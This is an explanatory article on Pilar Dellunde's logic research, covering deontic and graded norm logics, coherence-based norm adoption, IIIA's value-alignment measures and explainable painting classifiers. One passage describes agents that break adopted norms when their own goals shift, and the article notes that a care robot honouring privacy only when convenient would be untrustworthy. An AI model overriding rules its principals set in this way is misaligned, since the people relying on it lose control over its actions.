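# Pilar Dellunde on formal approaches to trustworthy AI and value alignment

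## Pilar Dellunde's work and the ideas it uses

Pilar Dellunde i Clavé is a logician in the philosophy department of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). She started in pure mathematical logic, then moved to logics in which a statement can be partly true and to programs that weigh arguments against each other. In the last few years she has turned to ethical questions about the design of artificial intelligence, such as algorithms that discriminate and AI for people with disabilities. Her views on what makes an AI system trustworthy are spread across separate works, most of them co-authored.

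She earned her degree in 1988 and her doctorate in June 1996, both at the Universitat de Barcelona, according to the research portal of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). CCiL, a Barcelona programme in cognitive science and language, lists her as a full professor on its page *Pilar Dellunde i Clavé*. She has also been listed as an adjunct scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), which is on the UAB campus in Bellaterra and belongs to CSIC, Spain's national research council. That listing appears in an earlier version of the institute's staff list, IIIA-CSIC's *Personal y estudiantes*. A later version, IIIA-CSIC's *Staff & Students*, does not include her, so the post seems to have ended.

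### What a formal logic is

Picture an app through which neighbours ask one another for help. (This one is invented, though Dellunde has worked on a project with a real one.) Pere needs somebody to help carry a sofa upstairs, and Marta, another member, may or may not see the request. The people who run the app want it to follow one rule:

*If a member lives near the person asking, and the member is free, then the app shows that member the request.*

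A formal logic starts with a language, meaning a fixed stock of symbols and a grammar for combining them. For Marta, the rule becomes

Near ∧ Free → Shown

where ∧ stands for "and" and the arrow for "if … then". Meaning comes next. Each of the three statements can be true or false, which makes eight possible situations, and the formula counts as false in exactly one of them: Marta is near, Marta is free, and the app does not show her the request. The last part is proof, a set of permitted steps from some formulas to others that depend only on the shape of the formulas. From the rule and the two facts "Marta is near" and "Marta is free", two steps lead to "the app shows Marta the request": join the facts with "and", then apply the rule. A computer can take those steps, or check them, with no idea of what a neighbour is.

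The guide to *Logic*, Dellunde's introductory course at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, names four basic notions: logical consequence, satisfiability, consistency and logical equivalence. Satisfiability is probably the one an app designer needs most. A set of formulas is satisfiable if some situation makes all of them true together. Suppose the people who run the app add a second rule, that it never shows requests to anyone under eighteen. The app can follow both rules until a sixteen-year-old with a free evening moves in next door to Pere, when it has to break one of them. A program that tests for satisfiability can find this conflict before anyone installs the app, provided someone thinks to include the case of a teenage neighbour.

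The rule also joins several conditions with "and" and draws a single conclusion from them. Logicians call such a rule a Horn clause, a form that recurs in Dellunde's research. They like Horn clauses because computers reason quickly even with large sets of them.

Her doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Model Theory of Equality-free Logic*, supervised by Ramon Jansana, was far from any of these uses. Model theory studies the relation between formulas and the situations, or models, that make them true. Ordinary logic has a sign for "is the same thing as", and without it a good deal becomes impossible to express. For example, "Exactly one neighbour answered Pere" means that somebody answered and that anyone who answered is that same person. Logic without equality can't express this, because none of its formulas distinguishes a street with one Marta from a street with two Martas who match in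 every respect that the language can mention.

### What a degree of truth adds

"Near" has no exact boundary. If 500 metres is near, then so is 501. With classical logic, the app's designers still have to choose a cutoff. Fuzzy logic, or many-valued logic, lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

Say that "Marta is near" is true to degree 0.8 and "Marta is free" to degree 0.7. How true is it that she is near *and* free? Fuzzy logicians have several answers, and three of them are standard:

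- Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.7.
- Product logic multiplies them, which gives 0.56.
- Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1 (stopping at 0 if the result is negative), which gives 0.5.

In all three logics, an "if … then" statement is completely true exactly when its conclusion is at least as true as its condition. So if the app's rule is completely true, "the app should show Marta the request" must be true to at least degree 0.7, 0.56 or 0.5, depending on the logic. If the app notifies people from 0.6 upwards, only the logic that gives 0.7 guarantees that Marta hears about the sofa. The mathematics doesn't determine which logic suits a help app, so somebody has to choose one, and Marta could reasonably ask them to explain their choice.

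The 0.8 is a degree of truth, which measures how well the word "near" describes where Marta lives. It is not a probability, because everyone knows where she lives. Dellunde has worked on both degrees of truth and probabilities. In 2021 she published a paper with Lluís Godo and Amanda Vidal on probabilistic argumentation, which takes conditional probability as its basis. Computational argumentation is the study of programs that represent arguments, record which ones attack which, and work out which survive. "Marta is near, so show her the request" is an argument, and "Marta has muted the app tonight, so leave her alone" attacks it. In 2020 Dellunde published a paper on belief merging, which means combining what several sources hold into one consistent set. That paper combines two of the ideas above by using Horn clauses in a many-valued logic.

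In Łukasiewicz logic, repeating a statement can also lower its degree of truth. If "Marta is free" has degree 0.7, "Marta is free and Marta is free" has degree 0.4. So it matters how many times an argument uses a premise, whereas classical logic lets you use one as often as you like. Logicians call systems that drop classical permissions of this type "substructural logics". From 2016 to 2019 Dellunde was a principal investigator in SYSMICS, a European exchange project on these logics.

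### From "does" to "must"

So far the rule describes what the app does. Its owners more likely mean that the app *must* show the request. That would make it a norm, a rule about what an agent (a person or a program) must, may or must not do.

The change looks small, but it upsets the account of meaning given earlier. If Marta is near and free and the app leaves her out, the formula Near ∧ Free → Shown is simply false, as a wrong weather report is false. The norm is not false at all. It stays in force, and the app has broken it. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, deals with this by means of an extra symbol, O, for "it is obligatory that":

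Near ∧ Free → O Shown

"Shown" does not follow from "O Shown", so the logic allows obligations to be violated. O also defines prohibition and permission. An act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

Deontic logic is a modal logic. MOSAIC's *what we do*, the web page of the project that followed SYSMICS, describes modal logics as ways to reason about "modes of truth", including what someone knows or believes, what holds at a given time, and what norms require. MOSAIC aimed to study such modes on top of substructural logics, including fuzzy logic. The app's norm needs both modal and fuzzy logic, because "must" is a mode of truth and "near" comes in degrees. The project's planned applications were knowledge representation, legal reasoning, data privacy and security, and the analysis of natural language. Dellunde studies a narrower version of the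 question in the logics of norms she co-authored.

### From norms to values

If the app follows its norm exactly, every free neighbour sees every request. Pere may then discover that strangers two streets away know he is ill and alone. The app would have harmed privacy, which the members care about, without breaking any rule.

Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values. Pere's evening shows that obeying norms is not enough, because somebody must first work out which norms serve which values. This was the subject of AppPhil, short for Applied Philosophy for the Value-Based Design of Social Network Apps. The project's members wanted people to control their technologies and the rules that govern them, even as a community's values change. CSIC's *Proyectos de HD del Instituto de Investigación en Inteligencia Artificial* sets out the steps: understand the relevant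 values, formalise the relation between values and norms, and find a formal language for the norms that people can understand and discuss. The test case was uHelp, a real app for asking for and giving help within a network of friends, friends of friends and so on. The team committed to analysing the values behind the app's norms and involving the communities that use it.

The description of AppPhil uses the term "value-based engineering", so counting the project as work on value alignment is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It is the closest of Dellunde's projects to that topic. Her share of the work is less clear. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists her as principal investigator, while CSIC lists Nardine Osman, a scientist at IIIA. They most likely shared the role.

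### The case for writing rules in logic

Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on because it is lawful, fair, explainable and open to correction, among other things. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for its output that a person can understand and check. If Marta asks why she never saw the request about the sofa, an app that runs on the written rule can report that the second condition failed because her status was "busy". She can then check this in her settings.

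Suppose the app instead learned whom to notify from a million past requests. It would then be a data-based system, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Its decision about Marta would depend on a great many numbers adjusted during training, and nobody could point to the line of code that left her out. A second program can produce a plausible reason afterwards, but that reason may not match what the first program computed. Dellunde and several colleagues have worked on the alternative, classifiers that give their reasons as logical rules, in the modest setting of classifying paintings.

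The general argument for formal methods is that people can inspect a rule written in logic before the system runs and derive its consequences, including the unwelcome ones, as with the teenage neighbour. When something goes wrong, they can also trace the violation to a particular rule and fact.

Only part of this argument is Dellunde's own. The point about inspection is close to AppPhil's aim of a language that people can understand and discuss, but AppPhil was a team project. Derivation is central to UAB's *Lògica Computacional* (2025), the guide to a first-year course in the university's AI degree. Dellunde is the course's contact lecturer and Roger Deulofeu teaches it. The guide presents logic as a way to represent knowledge, a system of reasoning, a tool of analysis and a programming language, and students learn to state problems in logic and solve them with satisfiability algorithms.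 The point about tracing violations is common in the field and doesn't appear in AppPhil's stated aims or the guides to Dellunde's courses.

Those guides also address the weak spot, which is the step from ordinary life into formulas. *Lògica Computacional* covers translation from natural language, and its limits, for each of the two logics it teaches. UAB's *Logic* (2026), for another first-year course with Dellunde as contact lecturer, adds that arguments in real contexts may contain "problematic assumptions, stereotypes, or generalisations" which the study of valid form leaves aside. If the app showed requests only to members with high ratings, anyone could read that rule and verify that the app follows it. But if members gave worse ratings to neighbours with foreign names, no proof from the rule alone would reveal this. Dellunde wrote about discrimination by algorithms in a 2023 article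 with Oriol Pujol and Jordi Vitrià.

### Projects and teaching

The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona records five recent projects with her name on them.

| Project | Dates | Her role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSMICS | March 2016 – February 2019 | Principal investigator | Substructural logics |
| AppPhil | April 2018 – April 2021 | Principal investigator | Values and norms in social network apps |
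| MOSAIC | September 2021 – April 2026 | Principal investigator | Modal logics on a substructural base |
| UAB-Cruïlla chair | January 2023 – June 2027 | Investigator | AI in music and the arts |
| Engineering Care in Nursing Homes | September 2023 – August 2026 | Investigator | Robots and older people |

Her title in MOSAIC presumably applied only to UAB's share of the project. The University of Bologna, one of the partners, names CSIC as coordinator, and CORDIS, the European Union's project database, lists 21 other participants.

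Of Dellunde's projects, the nursing-home project is the furthest from formal logic and mathematics. Miquel Domènech leads it. Joan Moyà-Köhler, one of the collaborators, published a systematic review with Dellunde in September 2025 on AI systems for people with Down syndrome.

Her teaching has moved in a similar direction, and partly back again. For several years she taught an optional course on the philosophy of artificial intelligence to third- and fourth-year philosophy students. Each time, the course opened by asking whether a machine can create, think or have emotions, and whether we need alternative logics to represent new kinds of knowledge. These questions drew on a picture of people and artificial agents living together in communities with norms quite unlike today's.

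UAB's *Filosofía de la inteligencia artificial* (2019) lists modal, temporal, epistemic, deontic and fuzzy logic among the course's topics, along with deep learning and algorithmic bias, creativity and emotions, and the ethics of social robots. A test on the logics and social robotics counted for 40 per cent of the mark. Dellunde taught the course with Vicent Costa three years later, and UAB's *Filosofía de la inteligencia artificial* (2022) replaces the list of logics with one topic on knowledge representation, natural language and explainability. It also adds topics on gender and on the ethical, social and epistemological challenges of machine learning. A third of the mark went to a piece of applied philosophy that students chose, such as organising a round table or drafting a code of ethics.

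The readings changed less. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think stayed on the list throughout, as did introductions to AI by Margaret Boden and Jack Copeland. Nick Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* also stayed, even after fuzzy logic was no longer a topic. Every version included science fiction. The 2019 list had Carme Torras's novel *The Vestigial Heart*. UAB's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included two books by Mark Coeckelbergh on the ethics of AI and robots, and immersive role-playing games in class.

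None of these three guides lists "value alignment" as a topic. It appears in UAB's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but by then David Casacuberta, a former investigator in AppPhil, had taken over the course. In 2026/27 Dellunde is responsible for introductory logic. The first topic includes "Logic and artificial intelligence", and one of the workshops uses deductive board games. The set book is *Forallx Barcelona*, which she and Deulofeu translated and adapted in 2026 from an open textbook by P. D. Magnus.

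## Norms and values written in logic

Dellunde's papers on norms date from 2007 to 2009 and belong to research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, sometimes along with people, interact under common rules. Their examples are about bargaining, shopping and river water, so one invented example will help to compare the papers.

Rosa is eighty-four and has fallen twice. Her care robot has a camera and two norms to follow. The camera must be off while she is in the bathroom, to protect her privacy, and on whenever she is walking, to prevent another fall. These norms conflict when she walks in the bathroom.

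### A set of norms as an operator

Modal logic represents a system as a set of states with steps between them. □φ means that φ holds after every possible step, and ◇φ means that it holds after at least one. In *On the Multimodal Logic of Normative Systems*, written for a 2007 workshop, Dellunde (2008) treated a set of norms as a list of forbidden steps or forbidden sequences of steps. Each list has its own □. If p stands for Rosa's privacy norms, □ᵖφ means that φ holds after every step those norms allow. Dellunde reads this as "φ is obligatory" under those norms.

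If Rosa is at the bathroom door, □(Bathroom → Off) is false because nothing in the robot's wiring turns the camera off when she goes in, but □ᵖ(Bathroom → Off) is true because the privacy norms rule out the step in which she goes in and the camera keeps running.

Dellunde's own example is a rule from automated bargaining, that an agent may not make two different offers in a row:

□Offer(x) □Offer(y) ⊥  (for x different from y)

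The symbol ⊥ stands for a statement that is always false. The formula places ⊥ after an offer of x followed immediately by an offer of y, which indirectly forbids that sequence.

Dellunde proved that, for any logic in a broad family that includes many logics of time, knowledge and communication, copying the axioms once for each set of norms gives axioms for the enlarged logic. She also proved that the enlarged logic has no new theorems in the old vocabulary. If a program can decide what is a theorem of the old logic, a program can do so for the new one as well. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues had already defined operators of this kind for one logic of branching time in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, and Dellunde extended the approach to the whole family.

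Engineers would probably care most about her result on model checking, in which a program checks whether a formula holds in a finite model. For the standard logic of branching time, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. Rosa's engineers could use model checking to find out, before Rosa does, whether a robot that obeys the privacy norms can still reach a state in which a nurse knows about a fall in the bathroom. It can't if every route to that state depends on the camera.

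Dellunde's companion paper, *On the Multimodal Logic of Elementary Normative Systems*, orders sets of norms by strictness, from one that forbids nothing to one that forbids every step. It also gives a consistency test for protocols made of forbidden sequences. A protocol is consistent if every sequence it allows has at least one permitted continuation, so agents always have a legal move.

Rosa's two norms together fail that test. Once she walks into the bathroom, one forbids the camera to be on and the other forbids it to be off. The logic can reveal this deadlock but not resolve it, because it classes each step only as legal or illegal. It also uses "obligatory" broadly, for anything that stays true after every legal step, including the fact that Rosa is over eighty.

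### Giving an obligation a degree

One way out of the deadlock is to rank the norms. Dellunde and Godo (2008), in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, started from standard deontic logic, the simplest logic with the obligation operator O. They put a second operator in front of it, so that

r → N O Off

means that the norm "the camera must be off" has a priority of at least r, a number between 0 and 1. The obligation itself remains simply true or false. In the help app, 0.8 measured how well the word "near" fitted Marta's address, whereas here the number measures how much a norm matters.

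The formula N O Off is interpreted over a set of possible worlds, in some of which the norm O Off is in force. A measure assigns a number to each relevant set of worlds, and the degree of N O Off is the number for the set where O Off is true. Dellunde and Godo offer two kinds of measure. The operator N, which expresses priority, uses a measure that gives two norms together the smaller of their two degrees, and only the order of the numbers matters. The operator P uses ordinary probability.

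Rosa's case makes a small illustration. Suppose her family settle on these priorities for the moment she is walking in the bathroom:

0.6 → N O Off  (privacy)

0.9 → N O On  (fall prevention)

Standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations to hold, since the camera can't be on and off at the same time. Together they have the smaller of their two degrees, 0.6, so the family's list contains a contradiction to degree 0.6. To resolve it, only conclusions with a degree above 0.6 are kept. This keeps "The camera must be on", which has degree 0.9, and removes "The camera must be off", which has degree 0.6. The result would be the same if the first obligation had degree 0.61 instead of 0.9.

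Dellunde and Godo apply this rule to a company that gives discounts to premium customers but not on special orders. John is a premium customer with a special order. The norm against discounts on special orders ranks higher, so he pays full price.

The rule can also discard norms that play no part in the conflict. Suppose the robot must also knock before it enters a room, with priority 0.5. Knocking conflicts with nothing, but the rule drops this norm too because 0.5 is below 0.6. The rule comes from possibilistic logic, a neighbouring theory that tolerates partial contradictions. Dellunde and Godo's own axioms give a contradiction degree 0, so strictly speaking the family's list has no model in their logic.

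Probabilities behave differently because the two norms can't both be in force, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This excludes 0.6 and 0.9 but allows 0.6 and 0.4, which would express uncertainty about which norm applies. In the paper's example, a disabled shopper chooses between two supermarkets by how likely each is to have an accessible entrance and to keep its reserved parking spaces free. Dellunde and Godo call this the probability of compliance, but their formula measures how likely it is that an accessible entrance is *obligatory*. Even if the duty is certain, a supermarket can ignore it. The official grammar can't express how likely a supermarket is to comply, because P applies only where every statement is within the scope of an O.

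The main theorem is a completeness result. For the priority version, a conclusion about graded norms holds in every model of the premises exactly when it is derivable from the axioms. Dellunde and Godo prove this by replacing each formula such as N O Off with a plain variable, which reduces the question to one about Gödel logic, where the answer was known. In the weaker theorem for the probability version, the degree to which a formula is provable equals the lowest degree it takes in any model, with both degrees taken as limits.

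So if the robot's software reports that the camera must stay on, Rosa's daughter can ask for the derivation and have another program check it. Some derivations may seem strange, because in standard deontic logic "the robot must call a nurse" implies "the robot must call a nurse or start a fire". Dellunde and Godo acknowledge that this logic has paradoxes, and present their work on it as a first step towards adding grades to better deontic logics.

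### Adopting a norm because it fits

The family's ranking stays the same whatever happens to Rosa. In *Formalizing Deductive Coherence*, Joseph, Dellunde and colleagues (2008) objected to fixed priorities because they make all agents of the same type resolve a conflict in the same way. They wanted each agent to weigh a norm against everything else it holds at the time. Joseph, Sierra and colleagues (2009), with Dellunde as fourth author, developed the idea in detail in *Deductive coherence and norm adoption*.

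The model draws on the philosopher Paul Thagard, who holds that people accept whatever fits best with the rest of what they think. Each of the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and norms becomes a node in a graph. The link between two nodes has positive strength if the items support each other and negative strength if they clash. If n is the number of further premises used, the strength is 1/(n + 1) when one item follows from the other, −1/(n + 1) when the two contradict each other, and 1/(n + 2) when they jointly prove a third.

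The program then splits the nodes into accepted and rejected. A positive link is satisfied if its two nodes are both accepted or both rejected, and a negative link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected.

score of a split = (total strength of the satisfied links, ignoring minus signs) ÷ (number of links)

The agent chooses the option with the highest score. Joseph and colleagues illustrate this with four formulas, which can be applied to Rosa's flat: "if Rosa has fallen, the floor sensor sounds" (the rule), "Rosa has fallen", "the sensor sounds" and "the sensor is silent". The agent initially believes the rule and that the sensor is silent. Six links connect the formulas. The first three formulas support one another, at 0.5 for each pair. "The sensor is silent" conflicts with "the sensor sounds" at −1, and with the rule and "Rosa has fallen" at −0.5 each.

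| Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| rule, silent | fallen, sounds | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| rule, fallen | sounds, silent | 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25 |
| rule, fallen, sounds | silent | 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.58 |

Joseph and colleagues give the last two scores, and the first follows from their formula. The bottom row satisfies every link and scores highest, which is odd because anybody who trusts the rule and hears no alarm should conclude that Rosa is fine, as in the top row. The bottom row's split accepts a fall and an alarm, and rejects the silence. Swapping the two sides never changes a score, so the agent could also keep the silence and reject the rule. To break such ties, Joseph and colleagues suggest preferring the side with the more obvious statements, the tighter links or the larger number of items. They also caution that the method is better at finding which statements can be accepted together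 than at deciding which to accept.

Norms in the graph have grades, expressed in the graded logic of Dellunde and Godo with slightly different notation. The logic is adapted loosely, using the probability version but treating the numbers as priorities. If the agent believes to degree r that an obligation is feasible, and the obligation has grade s, it forms an intention with the smaller of the two degrees. It adopts the norm if the norm ends up on the accepted side. If later information moves the norm to the rejected side, the agent breaks it.

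The worked example is a dispute between two states in southern India. In 1892 one of them faces a treaty that would oblige it to release 300 billion cubic feet of water a year to its neighbour, which threatens military force if it refuses. Adding the treaty worsens its graph's score from 0.32 to 0.225, but nothing in the graph clashes yet, so the best split accepts everything and the state signs. By 1991 industry and growing cities have raised its water use, strengthening the belief that it can't meet its own needs. The best split now rejects the obligation, and the state breaks the treaty.

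The 2008 version used a different test. It multiplied the strength of each link by the agent's confidence in both ends, then compared the future in which the state signs with the one in which it refuses. Signing scored 0.28 and refusing 0.19, so the state signed. That test required a norm to score higher than its absence, while the later one requires only that the norm not be rejected.

This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the beliefs and their degrees, the historical outcome was already known, and they left experiments for later. They concede that coherence based on deliberation or explanation would probably suit decisions better than coherence based on deduction. Finding the best split is also NP-complete, so they use approximations for large graphs.

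Joseph and colleagues count it as a success that the agent can violate a norm for its own reasons, because a society of agents needs members who notice when a rule has stopped working. That is sensible for states negotiating over a river, but it raises a further difficulty for trustworthy AI. Rosa's family would probably not want a robot that respects her privacy only while this suits its other goals.

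### How IIIA defines alignment with a value

None of these papers investigates whether the norms are good ones. Joseph and colleagues come closest, remarking that a norm's grade could reflect the social goals it helps to achieve. Other researchers at IIIA, the institute in Bellaterra, study how norms relate to such goals. According to IIIA's *Ethics and AI* page, their research theme aims for AI systems that are driven by people's needs and values and are under democratic control. The theme's contact person is Nardine Osman, who also worked on AppPhil. Montes and Sierra (2020) go further, saying that it should be possible to prove that a system complies with our values.

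For that, somebody has to define compliance. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, offered a definition that they had first brought to a workshop in 2019. They treat a value as a preference between states of the world. For a given person and value, each step from one state to another gets a number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the new state is better. A norm changes where steps lead. In their example, a 20 per cent income tax turns "salary arrives" into a step that leaves you with 80 per cent of it. The alignment of a norm with a value is then an average over the world with the norm in place:

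alignment = (sum of the numbers for all steps on all paths) ÷ (total number of steps)

A simplified example of Rosa's privacy norm has only two possible evenings, each with two steps. On both evenings, the camera turns off as she enters the bathroom, which is worth +0.4 to her in privacy, and the second step doesn't affect privacy. The norm's alignment with privacy is the average over all four steps, 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. On one evening, the second step is a fall that nobody sees, worth −0.8 in safety, so the norm's alignment with safety is −0.8 ÷ 4 = −0.2. If privacy and safety count equally, the norm's overall alignment is zero.

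This treats the two evenings as equally likely. If the average instead assumes that Rosa falls on one evening in a hundred, alignment with safety rises to −0.004 and the overall result to about 0.1. The norm now counts as good, although Rosa, the robot and her values are the same. Sierra and colleagues say that equal weights are unrealistic and that known probabilities could replace them. They also leave open how to combine several values, or the values of several people, such as Rosa and her daughter, who might put different numbers on the same steps.

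The definition also averages over the world with the norm without comparing it to the world without the norm, so a norm that did nothing would score well if Rosa's life were improving anyway. A second measure, relative alignment, subtracts one norm's score from another's. Subtracting the score of a norm with no effect would solve this problem.

According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), by Marc Serramia and colleagues, researchers often use functions that score how far a norm promotes a value but seldom define them mathematically. Sierra and colleagues are an exception. A year later, in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) wrote that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and they offered one that draws on social psychology.

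Newer work at the institute concerns systems that learn. In 2026 Manel Rodríguez Soto and seven colleagues published *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, which IIIA lists under the theme. A reinforcement learner tries different actions and settles on whatever earns the most reward, so the designer has to set the rewards so that respecting the values earns the most. Suppose Rosa's robot earns 10 points for a quick round of the flat and 7 for a slower round in which it knocks on doors. A bonus for knocking changes the best behaviour only if it is worth more than 3 points. In general, a proof about incentives covers only the behaviour that earns the most, so a robot that has learned imperfectly may still walk in on Rosa without knocking.

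Dellunde is close to this research but not part of it. The theme's researchers include Carles Sierra and Marco Schorlemmer, her co-authors on coherence, and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar, who co-wrote with Sierra the temporal logic that she generalised. In November 2026, the theme's page did not list Dellunde among its researchers or as an author of its publications since 2021.

Dellunde and Sierra and colleagues both treat a norm as a change to what can happen next, though Dellunde's norms remove steps from a system and Sierra and colleagues' norms redirect them. Both also attach numbers to norms. In Dellunde and Godo's logic, somebody has to supply the number, while Sierra and colleagues calculate theirs from preferences. It would be natural to use alignment scores to set the priorities in the graded logic, but none of these papers does so.

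### Formulas or ordinary language

In all this work, somebody chooses the numbers. The family decided that preventing falls outranks privacy, and the consequences then follow from that choice by logic. The proofs are also about a model, so if the model has no state in which Rosa covers the camera with a towel, they don't apply to that situation.

Leading AI laboratories have instead stated values in ordinary language. Anthropic does this for its model Claude in a document it calls a constitution, which it uses in training. The argument for this approach is that a list of norms is no help in situations it does not cover. A document that explains why privacy matters may give the robot at least some guidance when Rosa reaches for the towel.

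A defender of formal methods could fairly reply that a constitution in prose moves the choice between privacy and safety into the trained network, where Rosa's family can't read it or argue with the figure of 0.6. Even a good test of a trained model covers only the cases that somebody tried, while a model checker covers every case in the formal model. If the robot's camera has a few hundred relevant states, a program can fully verify the norm "never on in the bathroom unless a nurse has asked".

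The two approaches can also be combined. A learned system could talk with Rosa and interpret what she wants, while a small set of verified norms controls the camera and the door. Translating her wishes into norms would be the hard part. When Rosa says she doesn't want to be watched, somebody still has to decide whether that includes the floor sensor. IIIA accepts that people can't be expected to debate their values in a formal language, and its plans include software to translate between formal and everyday language. It also warns that people may agree on something unethical or illegal, which neither a proof nor a well-trained model would correct.

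## Classifiers that give their reasons as logical rules

Translating ordinary words into formulas is easier when the words describe something a computer can count. Art historians say that Baroque painters set dark colours against pale ones, that Impressionists painted blue and grey shadows, and that Post-Impressionists liked vivid colours that don't match nature. Dellunde, Vicent Costa and Zoe Falomir turned these remarks into a program that recognises a painting's style and gives its reasons. Falomir, a computer scientist, had already built a model of how people name colours. They tested a pilot version, SHE, in 2018, and their paper *The logical style painting classifier based on Horn clauses and explanations (ℓ-SHE)* describes the full version.

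### One painting, step by step

The program gives each pixel one of 37 colour names, such as "black", "pale yellow" or "dark turquoise", according to its hue, saturation and lightness. Then it calculates how much of the picture each colour covers. In Velázquez's *Equestrian Portrait of Prince Balthasar Charles*, black covers 36.2 per cent and dark grey 11.7 per cent. The dark colours together cover 66.7 per cent, so "this painting is dark" is true to degree 0.667.

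ℓ-SHE uses nine traits of this kind and one Horn clause for each style. The clause for Baroque is

(dark, 0.76) & (not pale, 0.84) & (contrast, 0.90) → Baroque

The number beside each trait is the level at which a painting fully meets the condition. For darkness, that level is the median darkness of thirty Baroque paintings. In the version that uses Łukasiewicz logic, a painting's score for the condition drops by the amount it falls below that level.

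| Trait | Level in the portrait | Level required | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Not pale | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Łukasiewicz's "and" adds the three degrees and subtracts 2, so the portrait is Baroque to degree 0.84. (A sample printout in the paper has 0.875, which doesn't change the outcome.) The other two clauses give 0.78 for Impressionism and 0.53 for Post-Impressionism, so the portrait is classified as Baroque.

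The program has a stock sentence for each trait and prints it if the trait's degree passes a threshold. The portrait passes all three Baroque thresholds, so the program prints the sentences about its darkness, contrast and lack of pale colours. Impressionism scores less than 0.15 below Baroque, so the program adds that the painting may be Impressionist because of its many colours, variety of hues and amount of blue.

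These explanations are faithful by construction because the program takes its reasons from the same degrees it used to decide the style, so no second program is needed to infer them. But somebody still has to match each sentence to the right degree. The paper's definitions swap the sentences for contrast and paleness, so each is attached to the other's degree. This is probably just a slip in the notation, since the program code lists the traits in a different order.

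The rule is short enough for a reader to find such a slip. It also measures contrast by adding the dark and pale areas together, so a solid black canvas scores 1 for darkness, 1 for not being pale and 1 for contrast, which makes it fully Baroque under the rule.

### How often the classifiers are right

Costa and colleagues tested ℓ-SHE with the three fuzzy logics from the help-app example, each extended with constants for the required levels. They used 90 paintings to set those levels, then tested the program on the same 90 and on another 247. Both sets contain only works by Velázquez, Vermeer, Monet, Renoir, van Gogh and Gauguin. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

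| Logic | First set (90) | Second set (247) |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 73.3% | 60.2% |
| Product | 68.9% | 57.0% |
| Gödel | 65.6% | 48.2% |

The second column is the fairer test, and even there the choice of logic makes a difference of 12 points. The Gödel version recognises every Baroque painting in the second set, but it also classifies 64 of the 82 Impressionist paintings as Baroque. The condition about blue, which requires a level of 0.05 for Impressionism, helps to explain this. If a painting has 0.04, its degree for that condition is 0.99 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.8 in product logic and only 0.04 in Gödel logic. Gödel logic then takes the lowest degree in the clause as the result for the whole style, so a tiny shortage of blue can rule out Impressionism.

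The Łukasiewicz version's accuracy on Impressionism also falls, from 70 per cent on the first set to 40.2 per cent on the second. Costa and colleagues suspect that Renoir's portraits, which are common in the second set and scarce in the first, are the cause.

The researchers make their case to the public in an article written with Oriol Roca-Martín, *Innovative perspectives in the design of intelligent artwork classification algorithms* (Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, 2021). They say machine learning succeeds about 75 per cent of the time, but object that its reasoning is often practically impossible to trace and that it needs large databases. They admit that ℓ-SHE doesn't beat the best of these systems, but it offers explanations, simple training and concepts that they call "human-sized".

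Two years later, the loss of accuracy appeared smaller. *An art painting style explainable classifier grounded on logical and commonsense reasoning* (Costa, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2023) presented a successor named ANYXI, which has four traits for each style, calculates the required levels automatically from its training paintings, and can break ties. Dellunde helped to conceive and formalise it and to write the paper, while her three co-authors designed the experiments and analysed the data.

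They pooled the two sets of paintings and compared ANYXI with a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and with three methods that learn readable rules. They trained each method on nine tenths of the paintings and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

| Classifier | Correct | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 71.2% | not counted |
| ANYXI, best version | 70.6% | 3 |
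| FURIA (fuzzy rules) | 67.1% | 9.3 |
| GUAJE (fuzzy rules) | 66.2% | 79.1 |
| J48 (one decision tree) | 62.0% | 31.9 |

Scores typically varied by about 8 points from one round to the next, so the gap between ANYXI and the random forest is too small to show which is better. However, 70.6 per cent is the score of the best of six versions of ANYXI, and the worst scored 62.6 per cent. Every method received the same twelve numbers for each painting, so the comparison is decent evidence that three rules can use those numbers about as well as a forest can. The comparison does not test how much is lost by reducing a painting to twelve numbers. Deep neural networks reached about 79 per cent on other paintings in 2014, and a current model would probably recognise many of these pictures outright.

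### Do the explanations help anyone?

Costa and colleagues ran an online survey with 150 participants. Each participant read colour-based descriptions of the three styles and matched 15 paintings to them. The researchers left out answers about paintings that people already knew, and used 60 participants for the final analysis. These participants were right 78 per cent of the time, and Impressionism was the hardest style for them too.

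The researchers conclude that people can classify these styles by colour alone. The survey doesn't quite support this, because participants saw whole paintings and could have noticed the clothes, the subject or the brushwork. A comparison group without the descriptions would have helped. The survey also tested the descriptions, not ANYXI's explanations. The researchers judged those explanations themselves, using seven criteria for a rational explanation. ANYXI met four and GUAJE met five.

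GUAJE earned its extra point for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. ANYXI correctly classifies Monet's *The Saint-Lazare Station* as Impressionist, and its explanation lists the painting's range of colours, variety of hues, blue and grey. GUAJE also shows that the painting would be classified as Post-Impressionist if its vividness rose from 0.002 to 0.094. Counterfactuals are probably the most useful part of an explanation for anyone who wants to challenge a decision.

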